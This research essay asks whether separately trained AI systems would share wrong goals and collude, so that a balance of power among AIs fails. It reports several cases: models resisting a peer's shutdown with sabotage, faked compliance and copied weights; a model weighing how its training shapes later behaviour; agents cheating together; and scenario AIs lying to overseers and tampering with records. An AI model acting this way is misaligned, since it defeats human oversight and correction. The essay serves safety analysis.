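In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. They interpret its many indirect choices as revealing values that the direct answer conceals, but the discrepancy also shows that the model's answer depends on how it is asked.

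These exchange rates are sensitive to small changes in the fitted scores. The researchers modelled the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$ as $U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$. If two goods have the same slope $a$, the quantities that the model values equally have a ratio of

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}.$$

When $a$ is small, the model hardly distinguishes between saving one life and saving ten, so a small change in $b$ greatly changes the exchange rate. With $a=0.1$, a change of wording that moved $b$ by 0.2 would multiply the rate by 7.4. An extreme rate is therefore weaker evidence of a strong preference than it appears.

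Models can also agree on how they rate the listed outcomes without sharing a wrong goal. The more capable models tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which their own values changed, a tendency developers might not want, but they also tended to give lower ratings to gaining power by coercion, a tendency developers presumably do want. Mazeika and colleagues say that the lower ratings for value changes do not show that current models actively resist such changes. Where an outcome concerns "you", the word refers to a different system for each model, so identical utilities can favor different systems, which matters for whether the models would cooperate.

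### Systematic and random errors

A model has to go wrong in a consistent direction before its errors can reflect a goal, let alone one that it shares with another model. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent errors are by splitting them into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely random.

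For coding tasks, they scored each attempt by which tests the code passed. If a model's code passes a test with probability $p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, the failure rate, so variance makes up a fraction $p$ of the total error. For example, if the code passes the test in 30% of attempts, 30% of its error is random, and a second attempt after a failure would have a 30% chance of succeeding.

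Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The questions came from science and general knowledge exams, software repair tasks and tests of attitudes related to AI risk. In every case, the random share of the error was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long attempts were also more random than short attempts at the same question, despite being about as accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

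Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions but somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

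Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than pursue a stable goal. This is some evidence against a shared wrong goal in the models they tested. But bias, the systematic part of a model's error, doesn't always indicate a goal, because a model can also fail a test every time for lack of skill. The tasks also didn't test whether models would pursue the intended goal or a proxy that had earned the same reward in training. The researchers expect deviations from the training objective to shrink as models become more capable, but training doesn't penalize a proxy that earns just as much reward. They also warn that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to account for most of the error.

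Their split describes one fixed model, not several. Comparing models requires a further split of the bias. Let $f$ be one answer, $y$ the right answer, $\bar f_m$ the average answer of model $m$ and $\bar f$ the average over all the models. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f-y\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert \bar f-y\rVert^2}_{\text{common to the models}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar f_m-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{differs between models}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert f-\bar f_m\rVert^2}_{\text{random within a model}} .$$

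For example, suppose that ten models choose between an intended goal (scored 0) and a proxy (scored 1):

| Behaviour of ten models | Average proxy rate | Common | Between models | Within a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each picks the proxy 60% of the time | 60% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.24 |
| six always pick it, four never do | 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 |
| all always pick it | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first two groups have the same average, so a single figure for how often "AI models" misbehave would be the same for both. But only the second group includes some models that consistently pursue the proxy and others that consistently don't.

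### A model that reasoned about its own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman report on transcripts they reviewed at Apollo Research. GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in later models. It took this into account when deciding what to do. The scenarios did not mention training or future models.

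This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a wrong goal, let alone one it shares with other models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Protecting a goal from training also helps achieve almost any goal, much as collecting keys helped with opening chests, so two models with opposite goals could reason the same way. But as Højmark and Newman point out, a model could use this reasoning to preserve a bad goal by behaving well until training ended.

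Other companies' models may come to reason in a similar way because of how developers train them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of earlier reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw elaborate reasoning of that kind in its models by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. If reinforcement learning on graded tasks tends to produce such reasoning, more companies will probably see it in their models.

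Even models that all tried to earn reward might behave differently, because each would have to guess what the graders wanted. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise that it is being tested, but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for always obeying, when the test is whether it refuses dangerous instructions. Another model with the same goal would refuse if it guessed correctly.

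### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

Released models are also less independent than the number of companies suggests. Developers train on much of the same public text, which presumably includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off. Models may also be trained on one another's outputs, which is called distillation. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, distillation is the common explanation for how Chinese labs keep up with American ones, though its author doubts that it is the main factor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a comparison that listed both would count one model twice.

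Shared text and distillation could give models a real wrong goal in common, and anyone who hopes the models will check one another would have little reason to care where it came from. But these causes make it hard to predict whether systems with less shared history would agree. Behavior learned through distillation may also fail to carry over to new situations. When Yang and Park trained weak models to copy a strong model's outputs, the weak models still generalized poorly.

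A more basic problem is that when a scenario pushes every model towards the same action, their agreement may not reflect any lasting goal. For example, a model with a lasting goal of self-preservation might misbehave in 80% of trials, and a model that merely plays along with the story might do so in 60%. Seeing one model misbehave once would then raise the odds that it has the lasting goal, rather than playing along, by only a third. Testing more models would do little to separate the two explanations unless researchers knew these rates accurately.

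Researchers could allow for some of this if they knew how each company trained its models, but companies publish few details. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai scaled up GLM-5.2's fine-tuning recipe with a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, but did not disclose the training data specific to the new model. Outsiders who can't see the tasks and rewards can't check whether a proxy goal fit them as well as the intended goal did.

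### The missing experiment

A better experiment would take several large base models pretrained by different teams and fine-tune them all with the same reward and a known proxy. Suppose each model learns to buy train tickets and earns reward for choosing the cheapest. In every training example, the cheapest ticket is also the slowest and the first on the list. The instructions mention only buying a ticket, because a language model told to find the cheapest would have little need to learn the goal from reward.

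In the distinguishing test, the cheapest, slowest and first-listed tickets are all different. A fourth ticket that is none of these helps to detect mistakes caused by a lack of skill. The researchers would also record what each model chose before fine-tuning, since some might already favour cheap tickets.

Each base model would need many fine-tuning runs with different seeds. Five base models with 20 seeds each would take 100 runs. Even if all 20 runs of one model learned the same goal, the chance that another run would learn a different goal could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Researchers should also test each fine-tuned model many times, varying the wording and whether the prompt contains signs that it is a test. Otherwise they might mistake random choices or evaluation awareness for a difference in goals.

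To see why the seeds matter, imagine these results for two of the base models:

| Share of runs that choose... | Cheapest | Slowest | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Base model B | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Two runs from the same base model would agree 66% of the time, while two runs from different base models would agree only 17% of the time. Both base models learn a wrong goal in 90% of runs, so a test that only counted failures would not distinguish them. Someone with one released copy of each could not tell whether a difference between them came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning seed.

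Base models from different companies would still have overlapping pretraining text. To measure the effect of that overlap, researchers could pretrain smaller models on separate collections of text, with several seeds for each collection, and fine-tune them all in the same way. If models with no text in common still learned to buy the slowest ticket, shared text could not be the reason. Shared text probably would be the reason if these models agreed much less often than models pretrained on the same text.

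## Whether agents with the same wrong goal would act together

A *balance of power* among AI systems is a situation in which several systems of similar strength stop any one of them from taking control. The hope that this would keep people safe rests on four premises:

1. Several AI systems will have similar strength.
2. Their goals will differ.
3. Systems with different goals will resist one another's attempts to take control.
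4. That resistance will protect people.

Even if separately trained agents tend to learn the same wrong goal, they wouldn't necessarily act together, because two agents can want the same thing and be rivals for it. Agents with different goals might also cooperate at people's expense.

### Advocates of many AIs

OpenAI's founders made an early version of the argument in December 2015. Their launch statement said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). That month, Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy, "we want AI to be widespread" (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*). Sam Altman saw open research as a hedge against a single centralised AI, according to techyes' *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit* (2015). He compared many AIs to the many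 people who protect the world from Dr. Evil, a film villain, reasoning that most humans are good and can together contain the few who are not.

Altman's comparison depends on most of the AIs being good, not just on their having different goals, so it fails if most of them learn the same wrong goal.

*Should AI Be Open* disputes the premise that resistance protects people. It imagines a nuclear weapon so cheap that any household could build one. The elites celebrate because no country can now monopolise the bomb, and they send everyone the instructions. Within a week, both hemispheres are in ruins. Equal power doesn't protect anyone in this story because attacking is much easier than defending.

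Drexler (2019) makes a more developed case for using many AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes a wide range of specialised AI services instead of one general agent, and argues that people could use even superintelligent question-answering systems to work on AI safety because collusion among them is easy to prevent. He thinks collusion gets harder as the systems' capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he again considers what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI.

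Drexler's argument depends less on luck than Altman's. It relies on conditions that designers can arrange, such as what each system knows and what it gains by exposing another, rather than on training runs happening to produce different goals. But someone has to arrange those conditions, and that takes much more than companies releasing competing products.

### Two agents and one coin

A *self-regarding goal* is about the agent itself, such as its own reward, while a *world-directed goal* is about the state of the world, no matter who brings it about.

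Suppose two agents each care only about holding the one coin in a room. The same words, "I want to hold the coin", describe both goals, but only one agent can hold it at a time, so each has a reason to stop the other from taking it.

Now suppose the room contains many coins, and both agents want all of them moved to the right side. Each coin that either agent moves there is a gain for both. If one agent could move the coins faster alone, the other would have no reason to object to being switched off.

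Even these two could get in each other's way, for example by pushing coins into the same narrow gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination, and distinguishes it from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want. Agents that share a world-directed goal are therefore allies, but they may coordinate poorly.

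A guard makes the difference between the two kinds of goal clearer. Say that a person guards one coin, and the two agents can steal it only by working together, with a probability $q$ of success. If each wants to hold the coin and they agree to draw lots for it, joining the theft is worth $q/2$ to each. The guard offers a payment worth $r$ to an agent that reports the plot. Reporting is the better choice when

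$$r>\frac{q}{2}.$$

If the theft has a 60% chance of success, the break-even payment is 0.3 of a coin. With ten plotters drawing lots, it falls to 0.06 of a coin, which fits the idea that collusion is harder in a large group.

If both agents instead want the coin on the right, and would move it there after stealing it, the theft is worth the full $q$ to each of them, however many take part. A payment is worth nothing to either agent unless it can use the money to move more coins. The guard therefore has almost nothing to offer agents that share a world-directed goal, whereas a small payment can turn self-regarding agents against each other.

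This works only while the agents have little to gain from stealing. If they could steal everything the guard owns, including the money for rewards, the guard could offer them more than they expected to gain from the theft only if it was unlikely to succeed. Two agents that each want unlimited reward might therefore cooperate to seize the source of the reward and fight over it afterwards.

Self-regarding agents can also cooperate when they lose little by helping one another. In mid-June 2026, AI agents used one another's work to cheat on their task, an episode that OpenAI calls the "wiki incident". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, takes it as a sign that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate and form ad hoc groups. These agents need not have had a common goal for the world. A student who wants only a good mark for herself may still swap answers with a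 classmate, unless the teacher grades on a curve and helping the classmate could lower her own mark.

### What the games could show

Maze and game experiments barely test whether a goal is self-regarding or world-directed, because each agent is alone. The CoinRun agent's proxy, "run right", is about where the agent ends up. Two such agents could run right together without helping or hindering each other. Two agents that collect surplus keys would compete if they shared a maze, because only one of them could take each key.

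The agent that heads for a yellow gem is harder to classify because its goal might be "I reach the gem" or "something reaches the gem". In a maze with one agent, both goals lead to the same actions, so neither the training data nor the tests researchers have run distinguish between them. Agents with a goal agreement of 0.9 in such a test could therefore either help one another or fight if they were put together.

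A test could show whether an agent wants to reach a gem itself or wants the gem reached by any agent. It would put two agents in a maze with one gem and let one of them either walk to the gem or press a switch that lets the other reach it sooner. An agent with the first goal should walk, and one with the second should press the switch. The agents would need some training with a partner first, or they might treat each other as moving walls and fail for lack of skill. That training would have to teach them what the switch does without rewarding one goal over the other, which may not be easy.

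Language models' statements have a similar ambiguity. When the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that AIs should rule the world, it could have been expressing a preference for rule by AIs in general or by itself. Two models that wanted AIs in general to rule could be allies, but two that each wanted to be the ruler would have conflicting goals, even if they were exact copies.

### Different goals and one deal

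Systems with different goals may cooperate rather than resist one another, because fighting wastes resources. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, considers 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because the AIs can reason about one another's code, while people can't do so reliably.

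In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs made by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky also gives a version that relies less on logic, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that the superintelligence would divide the universe between them.

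AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes such a deal in detail. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals. They agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, which gets both of them into the military. They then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The public believes the successor will serve both countries, but it inherits the distorted values of the two AIs that built it, has no rival, and later kills almost everyone.

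Agents with different goals can sometimes make a deal more easily than agents with the same goal. In the scenario's other ending, the Chinese AI wants computing power and endless research tasks and cares little about Earth, while the American AI wants good things for Americans and their allies, so each can give up what it values least. Two agents that both want to control the same reward have no such trade to make.

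A discussion of *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* compares people in this position to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. The rivals understand each other better than the leader understands either of them, and they reach a deal at the developing country's expense. The analogy is reasonable but limited, since many rivals in history failed to reach a deal and went to war.

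### What it takes to keep a deal

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, accepts that two AIs would have a motive to cooperate but doubts that they could enforce an agreement. He illustrates the motive with invented odds, in an example where people get nothing whatever the outcome. If the two AIs fight, there is a 50% chance that both are destroyed, a 40% chance that the stronger one wins and a 10% chance that the weaker one does. If they instead hold a lottery that leaves one in control and deletes the other, with an 80% chance for the stronger AI and 20% for the weaker, both double their chances of winning. Any lottery that gave the stronger AI a chance between 40% and 90% would be better for both than fighting.

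The loser has to accept deletion, and no stronger third party exists to enforce the result. If the AIs build a successor together instead, the weaker one may be unable to tell whether the stronger one is cheating in the design. Both would also need to know how to give a new system exactly the goals they agreed on, which is the alignment problem that people haven't solved. A network's values may also be too mixed up with the rest of it to extract in a reasonable time. The longer all this takes, the more likely people are to notice. Gatlen thinks the two AIs might prefer to fight.

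AI 2027 answers the enforcement problem by having the two sides replace their old chips in step, using new ones that can run only the treaty-abiding AI. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its chips are new, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's, so cheating becomes more dangerous with each chip replaced. This deals with enforcement, but it assumes that both AIs can already build a successor with the right goals, so it leaves Gatlen's other objections unanswered.

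Neither side has much evidence, since the systems in question don't exist. Yudkowsky asserts without proof that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, but one can easily imagine a group of 20 systems in which one would do better by betraying the rest. His argument also concerns systems that can verify one another's commitments, which he says human-level intelligences can't do, so weaker systems would face more serious obstacles to a bargain.

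Agents that want the same state of the world can act together without dividing anything, enforcing a contract or merging their values, because each would already do what the other wants. They would still need to know that their goals match, and an agent with a different goal could lie about it. But two systems trained with the same recipe would have some reason to expect a match, and they would have more if there were good evidence that the recipe consistently produces the same wrong goal. A balance of power might therefore hold between moderately capable systems with different goals but fail between equally capable systems that want the same state of the world.

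### Would a system with the intended goal refuse?

A system that learned the intended goal might refuse the deal or report it. But in the second ending of AI 2027, the aligned American AI accepts the Chinese AI's offer. It secures most of the resources in space for its side and reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, while the Chinese AI gives its government a cover story. Americans benefit from the deal, and the Chinese leadership is eventually overthrown.

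*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up scenario with more rival companies, tests the idea harder. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, join forces. The American government orders Agent-4 and an aligned rival, Elara-3, to examine each other, and isolates the copies involved to prevent collusion. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then there are copies of it elsewhere.

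The two misaligned AIs later threaten war with conventional and biological weapons. They would probably lose, but Elara-3 cares about the people who would die and they don't, so they can demand more than their strength would justify. Elara-3 accepts a settlement that gives Deep-2 half of space and Agent-4 a quarter. It tells the White House, which agrees. Resistance from an aligned system does protect people in this story, but humanity survives with only the remaining quarter of space.

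Both scenarios are fiction, and their writers chose which systems were aligned. They are useful mainly for showing what a refusal would require. An honest system would have to exist, be strong enough to affect the outcome, and convince people that it is the honest one.

Some alignment researchers doubt that aligned and misaligned AI systems would exist side by side, because they expect nearly all systems to be similarly aligned or misaligned. They argue that training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use or fine-tune a copy of an existing system. Competitors that trained their own would copy a training method that had worked, because a failed run is so expensive. Early systems would also help build later ones and might pass on their faults.

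Critics reply that systems with similar algorithms can have different fine-tuning data, and that fine-tuning may affect alignment a good deal. The usual answer is that fine-tuning a very general system only directs it to a task, without changing its underlying goal. The experiments on current models don't clearly support either position, since base models and fine-tuning data both shaped behaviour. Even if every system were equally misaligned, their wrong goals could still differ.

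### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, tested whether current models would act to save another model from being shut down. It reports that all eight models did so at least some of the time, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. The models introduced deliberate errors into their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply and copied model weights to another server. In some conditions, the rate of such behavior reached 99%.

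The instructions didn't tell the model to protect the other model. Song said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the model was given a task and learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it read while doing it. This matters because Google DeepMind had suggested that earlier findings of self-preservation came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal.

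The models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. This suggests that a model might shield a peer without a bargain or any other shared goals, which is a reason to doubt that one company's model would police another's.

But protecting a model from shutdown is very different from helping it take control. The models may also have taken the test for a story about loyal machines and played along, which is a problem with many tests of released models. And the experiment didn't measure how often a model would report a peer that was plainly doing harm. A better test of the balance-of-power argument would give a model evidence that another model was stealing money or disabling safeguards, offer it an easy way to tell a person, and vary whether the two models shared a developer, a base model or a goal.

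### Failing at the same moment

Agents with the same wrong goal can fail in the same situation without cooperating or even knowing about one another. For example, two CoinRun agents with the same proxy both ignore a coin in the middle of the level, because moving the coin there triggers the same mistake in each.

Suppose three companies' AIs monitor a payment system, and each has learned to pursue its own approval ratings instead of preventing theft. Missed thefts normally bring complaints, so the AIs do the job well. Then an outage cuts off the complaints, and all three stop catching thefts on the same afternoon. Because each pursues only its own ratings, it might have reported the others for a reward, but none of them is checking any more. If each had a different weakness, the outage might have stopped only one of them.

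Paul Christiano described a larger version in *What failure looks like* (2019). A shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures make the disturbance bigger, so even systems that the first shock did not hit directly can end up further from the conditions they trained in and start to fail. People may be unable to recover because the systems they would rely on to respond are failing as well.

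Systems that are waiting for a chance to take control could also act together without communicating. In the scenario AI 2027, researchers separate copies of Agent-4 and question each one about its research. The copies all choose the same simple lie, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict one another when asked for details, which exposes the lie. Separate systems might likewise all treat the same public event as a signal to act, but they would probably need to communicate to carry out a complicated plan.

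A shared goal could also deprive people of warnings. A misaligned system that expects a successor with different goals may act early, while it is still weak enough to fail, because it will lose its chance if it waits. If it expects the successor to share its goal, it can wait. This applies only to goals about the outside world. A system that wants reward for itself gains nothing when its successor gets the reward, so it would still have a reason to act early. Less capable systems might also reveal their misalignment by misjudging their chances of success, whatever their goals.

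## How much protection several AI systems give when their goals are correlated

Suppose five companies train AI systems with the same recipe but different random seeds, and 10% of all runs of that recipe learn a wrong goal. The chance that all five systems learn a wrong goal seems to be $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. At least one system would almost always have the intended goal and could oppose the others if it was strong enough.

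That figure is right only if someone knows that $q$ is 10%, and usually nobody does. A developer who puts the risk at 10% may mean that one run in ten would go wrong, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of a flaw in the recipe that makes every run go wrong. The risk for a single system is the same either way, but the risk for five systems is very different.

### Independent draws that fail together

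Once $q$ is fixed, runs with different seeds are independent draws. When $q$ is uncertain, the chance that all $n$ systems go wrong is an average over the values it might take:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ wrong})=\mathbb{E}[q^n].$$

This is never smaller than $(\mathbb{E}[q])^n$ and can be far larger. For two systems, the difference between them is exactly the variance of $q$. Here are the results for five systems when the average of $q$ is 10%:

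| Belief about $q$ | All five wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| certainly 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| probably small, possibly large | about 1 in 100 | 26% |
| either 0 or 100% | 1 in 10 | 10% |

The middle row uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown proportion, with parameters 0.2 and 1.8. Most of its weight is near zero, but it has a long tail, and the correlation between any two systems' failures is one third. With parameters $a$ and $b$, the average works out as

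$$\mathbb{E}[q^5]=\prod_{i=0}^{4}\frac{a+i}{a+b+i}=0.10\times0.40\times0.55\times0.64\times0.70\approx0.0099.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next system is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. One wrong system is evidence of a bad recipe, so it raises the chance that the second is also wrong from 10% to 40%. This limits how much protection additional systems provide. Ten systems would all go wrong about 1 time in 320, compared with 1 in 10 billion if $q$ were known to be 10%.

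These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured $q$ for a commercial system, let alone how uncertain we should be about it.

The reasoning comes from software reliability. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions from teams with no contact would still tend to fail together if some inputs were harder than others. They give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random with equal odds, both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent, even though neither coin affects the other. In their model, failures are independent only if the failure rate is the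 same for every input, however low that rate is. The same algebra applies to $q$, although $q$ varies with what might be true of the recipe rather than from input to input.

Five correlated systems can still be much better than one. In the middle row, the risk that no system has the intended goal falls from 10% with one system to 1% with five. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures protection as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. By a similar measure, these five systems deliver 90% of the expected gain. The remaining risk is still about a thousand times what it would be if the systems failed independently, which matters a great deal if the failure is a catastrophe.

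### One wrong goal or several

Even if all five systems go wrong, they may pursue different goals. In the kitchen example, 40% of robots fetched green things and 10% fetched whatever was on the top shelf, so the wrong robots split 80/20, and two of them shared a goal 68% of the time. Five wrong robots would all share a goal with probability $0.8^5+0.2^5$, or about 33%. The probability would be 77% with a 95/5 split and 6% with an even split.

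Combining the 80/20 split with the middle row of the table gives about a 1 in 310 chance that all five systems share one wrong goal. The split is uncertain too, and averaging over it raises the chance for the same reason averaging over $q$ does.

Whether systems that share a wrong goal would help one another depends on whether that goal is about the system itself or about the outside world. Systems with different wrong goals might restrain one another, but none would be trying to protect people.

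### A mistake that AI programmers shared

Programs written by AI agents offer some data on how failures overlap across developers. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

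Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The task involves finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Even when two faulty programs came from different agents, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

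Ron and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every possible trio of programs voted. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, but most of the drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake: 44% of single programs failed at least once, compared with 32% of trios, and the trios that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average.

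The experiment covers one task, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language, and it concerns geometric mistakes rather than goals. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) covers three other tasks, using programs from 14 language models. Pairing programs could again improve reliability, especially when the two came from different sources. The size of the gain depended on the task, the programming language and the generation settings, and correlated failures remained.

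*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier findings that different models' errors become more correlated as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If goals also become more correlated, the most capable systems could be the worst at checking one another.

### One outlier among many

The voting programs did best against a fault that only one of them had. A group of AI systems should likewise cope best with wrong goals that are rare and unrelated. Suppose that one run in 500 produces an outlier, roughly the rate of the white-gem agent in the maze experiment. The chance that 500 separately trained systems include at least one is

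$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500}\approx 63\%.$$

There would therefore probably be at least one outlier, but it would face hundreds of systems that did not share its goal. The chance of four or more outliers among the 500 is only about 2%, and those outliers might well have different goals from one another.

This protection requires the other systems to notice the outlier and stop it in time. If one bad system could do irreversible harm alone, adding more systems would increase the danger, and correlation would reduce that danger. In the table above, the chance that at least one of five systems goes wrong is 41% when $q$ is certain to be 10%, but 10% when all the systems succeed or fail together.

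The calculation also applies to training runs, not copies. If five companies each trained one system and ran a million copies of it, there would be a 1% chance that at least one of the five systems was an outlier. If one was, a fifth of all the copies would have its goal.

### Finding a recurring wrong goal

A wrong goal that nearly every run learns is the most dangerous kind for a balance of power, but also the easiest to find. If 90% of runs learn it, a developer who trains three agents has a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 10% of runs learn a goal, a developer who trains ten agents still has a 35% chance of missing it. After finding a recurring goal, the developer can try to remove it. Langosco and colleagues largely did this by placing the coin at random in 2% of levels.

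Retraining is cheap only for small models, so a developer has to assume that larger models would learn the same goal as the small ones. They might not, because in the bracket experiment, adding a layer could change the rule that every run learned.

The test must also distinguish between the possible goals, as the green line did for the gem-and-line agents and the red line mostly did not. Even with a good test, ruling out rare goals takes many runs. A hundred runs without an outlier are still consistent with an outlier rate as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate of one in 500 would take about 1,500 such runs. Those 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor in the small maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built, and about 60,000 hours in the original maze.

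Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers should look for signs of outlier behaviour early in a frontier model's training, to avoid having to retrain it. They don't suggest what the signs would be, but Yang and Park found a weak one for their geometry task. Before fine-tuning their pretrained models, they tested each with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's internal activity. The 10% of models with the best probe results included 7 of the 15 that later generalized best, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The probe is useful for choosing which models to examine, but it missed more than half of the best ones.

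### Varying the recipe on purpose

Developers could also try to make failures less correlated by training systems differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the software model to versions written by different methods. If recipes $A$ and $B$ have uncertain failure rates $q_A$ and $q_B$, one system from each will both go wrong with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[q_Aq_B]=\mathbb{E}[q_A]\,\mathbb{E}[q_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(q_A,q_B).$$

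The covariance is zero if the recipes' flaws are unrelated. It is negative if one recipe tends to work where the other fails, and two systems then give more protection than they would if they failed independently.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain how to divide versions among equally good methods when one working version is enough. The best plan uses every method and spreads the versions as evenly as possible. With the beta distribution from earlier and recipes whose flaws are unrelated, the chances for five systems are:

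| Recipes of the five systems | All five wrong |
|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 1 in 101 |
| A, A, A, A, B | 1 in 710 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 1 in 4,500 |
| A, A, B, B, C | 1 in 6,250 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 in 100,000 |

Changing the recipe of just one system cuts the risk by a factor of seven. This assumes that the systems' flaws are unrelated, but the circle mistake shows that different developers' systems can share a flaw. Littlewood and colleagues warn that variety can increase the risk when two out of three versions have to be right, even if the methods are equally reliable on average.

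Training AI systems on the same tasks in different orders requires no new data, but it is probably the least effective way to make their goals differ. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, task order had strong effects only when the two training goals shared a colour or shape.

Changing the data can have a much larger effect, as the coin and grammar experiments showed, though collecting a second dataset may be expensive. If a developer knows that every mug in the training kitchens is green, it is better to vary the mugs for every robot. Training different robots in different kitchens is more useful against coincidences nobody has noticed.

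Pretraining a separate base model takes the longest, at weeks or months, but it may also change the model's behaviour a lot. In the geometry task that Yang and Park used, the pretraining seed affected how well a model generalized far more than the fine-tuning seed did. Generalizing on that task is a skill, though, and a new seed might not change a goal that the pretraining text strongly favours. Developers could also lose this variety by copying from one another. Yang and Park copied the internal representations of 274 models, one at a time, into the same weak model. How well the weak model then generalized had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the source model did.

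A new architecture helps only if it makes a different goal easier to learn. Adding a layer could change which bracket rule a model learned, but three very different kinds of image network all relied on colour. A less familiar architecture may also need a lot of development before it performs as well as the standard one.

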